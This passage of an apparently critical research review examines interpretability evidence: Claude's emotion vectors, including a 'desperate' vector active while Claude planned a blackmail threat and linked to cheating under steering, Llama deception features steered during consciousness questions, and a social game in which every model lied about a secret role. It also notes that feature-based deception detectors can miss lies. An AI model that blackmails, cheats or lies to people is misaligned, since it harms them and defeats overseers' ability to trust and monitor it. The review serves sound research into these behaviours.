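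The Claude and Gemma results are also not fully independent, because Claude wrote the stories for both studies. Any habit it has in depicting emotions could affect both sets of vectors. Hollowell therefore limits the finding to emotion as Claude depicts it in fiction. In another check, pairs of vectors that pointed in similar directions also tended to be active on the same tokens of ordinary text (correlation 0.91). This adds little evidence, because two nearly parallel directions will give similar readings on almost any text.

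Individual labels did worse than the axes. The top 20 passages for each of 16 fear vectors contained only 72 different peaks out of a possible 320, and "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their top 20. Near-synonyms should overlap, but this is still a reason not to count 171 separate concepts. A more serious problem for the blackmail result is that most of the top passages for Gemma's "desperate" vector had no relevant emotional content. The vector peaked on citations and on words such as "don't", and one passage came from a patent for a combustion engine. Claude's "desperate" vector may be cleaner, since Anthropic reports that its vectors are most active on passages linked to the right emotion.

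Other work broadly supports the steering result. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model was steered between joy and anger, three raters who did not know which texts were steered unanimously recognised the intended tone. But steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity, so some of the effect was damage to the model's output. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) finds a similar circular arrangement of emotions in Llama and Qwen models, and proposes that steering alters behaviour by making particular words more likely. Anthropic has some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because steering with "desperate" sometimes increased cheating while the model's written reasoning stayed calm.

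These results support the claims that valence and broad emotion families such as fear can be decoded and that a direction tracks each of them, at least across whole passages. The evidence on the "desperate" vector comes close to supporting the claim that the model uses it, because the vector is active at the right moment in ordinary operation and steering with it has the expected effect. The obvious next tests are removing the vector during the blackmail task and steering in random directions of the same size. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) includes the random-direction control in some of its experiments on open-weight models. None of the tests addresses whether "desperate" is one of Claude's own units or a blend of several.

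### Deception features and claims of consciousness

Berg and colleagues first told seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models to focus on their own focusing, then asked what subjective experience there was, if any. Each model reported an experience in between 66 and 100 per cent of its replies. With control prompts, such as one about Roman history, six of the models almost never reported one. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, reported one every time even when it received only the question.

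To test whether such replies were role-play, the team used Llama and a dictionary of features from the company Goodfire. It chose features with labels such as "acts of deception and dishonesty", along with others about playing a character. After the same self-focusing prompt, the team asked Llama whether it was conscious, with an instruction to answer honestly. In each trial, the researchers suppressed or amplified two to four of the features together. Llama's answer was yes in 96 per cent of 50 trials with the features suppressed and in 16 per cent of 50 trials with them amplified.

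If the claims were role-play, amplifying role-play should have made them more common. Berg and colleagues therefore suggest that the result, taken at face value, means the denials may be the role-play. To support this, they applied the same steering to Llama as it answered TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama answered truthfully 44 per cent of the time under suppression and 20 per cent under amplification. Both figures come from a steered model, so the gap does not show whether suppression made Llama more truthful than usual or amplification made it less so.

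The study's controls are weaker than they appear. Llama never claimed experience after the control prompts, whichever way the team steered it, and Berg and colleagues take this to mean that the effect is specific to self-focus. But going from 16 to 96 per cent multiplies the odds of a claim by 126. If the odds after a control prompt were 1 in 100,000, the same multiplication would raise them to only about 1 in 800, and 20 trials would almost certainly produce no claims. Steering that made Llama more likely to say "yes" in general could therefore produce the whole pattern. Amplification also raised the average toxicity of answers to toxic prompts from 1.00 to 2.05 on a five-point scale, which suggests that it changes more than honesty.

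Berg and colleagues do not claim that the models are conscious. They accept that suppression might partly undo training that teaches models to deny consciousness, and that settling this would require models without such training. They also point out that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play, in which case role-play features would not reveal the imitation.

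### The same label in a game of lies

A test of the same kind of feature on actual lies gave a different result. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put 38 models in a social game where a player with a secret role wins by lying about it, and every model lied at least once. They then steered Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire features, including one labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". This is very probably the same feature that Berg and colleagues used, since the label and model are the same. Llama kept lying whether they turned this feature fully down or fully up, and no other feature they found by searching for deception stopped it when turned down. Steering features for bananas did control whether Llama mentioned bananas.

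DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and they ran few trials on many of the models. Their steering strength was also above the range that Berg and colleagues considered stable. Even so, if these features controlled honesty in general, suppressing them should have made some confessions more likely.

| Test | Result | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Not reported | The ten "seeds" per setting are repeated runs of Llama, not retrained dictionaries | Berg and colleagues |
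| Width or architecture | Not reported | One dictionary | Berg and colleagues |
| Random baseline | Not reported | No steering with randomly chosen features | Berg and colleagues |
| Probe agreement | Not reported | No comparison with a deception probe | Berg and colleagues |
| Steering and ablation | Steering passed on answers about consciousness and on TruthfulQA; ablation not reported | 96% against 16%; 44% against 20% | Berg and colleagues |
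| Steering, in the game | Failed | Llama still lied | DeLeeuw and colleagues |
| Language or wording | Not reported for steering | Five versions of the self-focusing prompt, all without steering | Berg and colleagues |
| Other models | Not reported for steering | The GPT, Claude and Gemini experiments used prompts only | Berg and colleagues |
| Discriminant | Not reported | No test on fiction, sarcasm or harmless role-play | Berg and colleagues |

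Evidence from other models and dictionaries does not fill the gaps. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" in a Gemma Scope dictionary did not activate during most of the lies, while one for secrecy activated reliably. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on dictionary features from Gemma 2 27B detect deception about as well as classifiers trained on the raw activations. This shows that the dictionary preserves relevant information, but not that any feature labelled "deception" carries it.

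Such classifiers may also rely on what a response is about. In a second experiment, on insider trading, DeLeeuw and colleagues could separate responses that made an illegal trade from refusals by their overall pattern of active features. The features that differed most included ones for securities regulation and for code that executes trades, which reflect the subject of the response more than any intent to deceive.

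The Llama features therefore do not securely reach any of the four grades for the label "deception". Berg and colleagues show that the features can influence what Llama says. They do not show that the features are active when someone deceives and inactive otherwise, or that Llama uses them to represent deception when nobody is steering it.

### Lies, fiction and sarcasm

The cheapest missing test needs no steering at all. *Case Study*, a scorecard for dictionary features on the Mechanistic Validity website, asks whether a "deception" feature stays silent on sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical cases, and says that researchers rarely check. A small set of texts would separate the main rival labels:

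| Text | If the feature means deception | If it means falsehood | If it means role-play or fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seller says that a cracked engine is sound | Active | Active | Silent |
| A guide gives the wrong date by mistake | Silent | Active | Silent |
| Someone in a storm says "lovely weather" | Silent | Active | Silent |
| An assistant plays a pirate who tells the truth | Silent | Silent | Active |
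| A villain in a novel lies to the hero | Unclear | Active | Active |

The villain case is inconclusive, because a representation of deception might properly include fictional deception. The truthful pirate is a more useful test, especially for the Llama study, which pooled features for deception with features for role-play. If some of the "deception" features were active on the pirate, the experiment would provide more evidence about role-play than about dishonesty.

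The same ambiguity weakens the result from the game. A model assigned a secret role is playing a part, so a feature that responded only to real deception might correctly remain inactive. But the Gemma features were also inactive on selected examples of insider trading, where the lie was not part of a game.

### Representing a state and being in it

If Claude's "afraid" vector passed every test in its table, Claude would represent fear and use that representation, but it might never be afraid. Similarly, a cardiologist uses a detailed concept of a heart attack every day without having one.

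The emotion vectors come from stories about characters, and they follow whichever emotion matters to the text at that point. "Desperate" was active while Claude read the executive's pleading emails, and again while it planned its own threat. Anthropic calls the overall pattern "functional emotions", meaning expression and behaviour modelled on human emotions and driven by these representations. Steering can help test that claim by showing whether the representations affect behaviour. The other tests compare activations with texts, outputs or other activations. None of the tests, including steering, can show whether a model feels anything, because a model that felt fear and one that did not could give identical results on all of them.

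A similar gap exists between representing deception and deceiving. A model that explains how a scam works needs the concept of deception but deceives nobody, while the models in the game lied when most of the labelled features were inactive. A detector built on those features could flag the explanation and miss the lie. Researchers can partly close this gap by comparing what a model says with what it was told, as they could in the game, where they had assigned each model the role it lied about.

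Researchers can check answers on TruthfulQA against known facts, but they cannot check Llama's claims of consciousness this way, because nobody knows whether Llama is conscious. Even if the Llama features did control honesty, an honest speaker reports what it believes is true, and it may be mistaken about itself.
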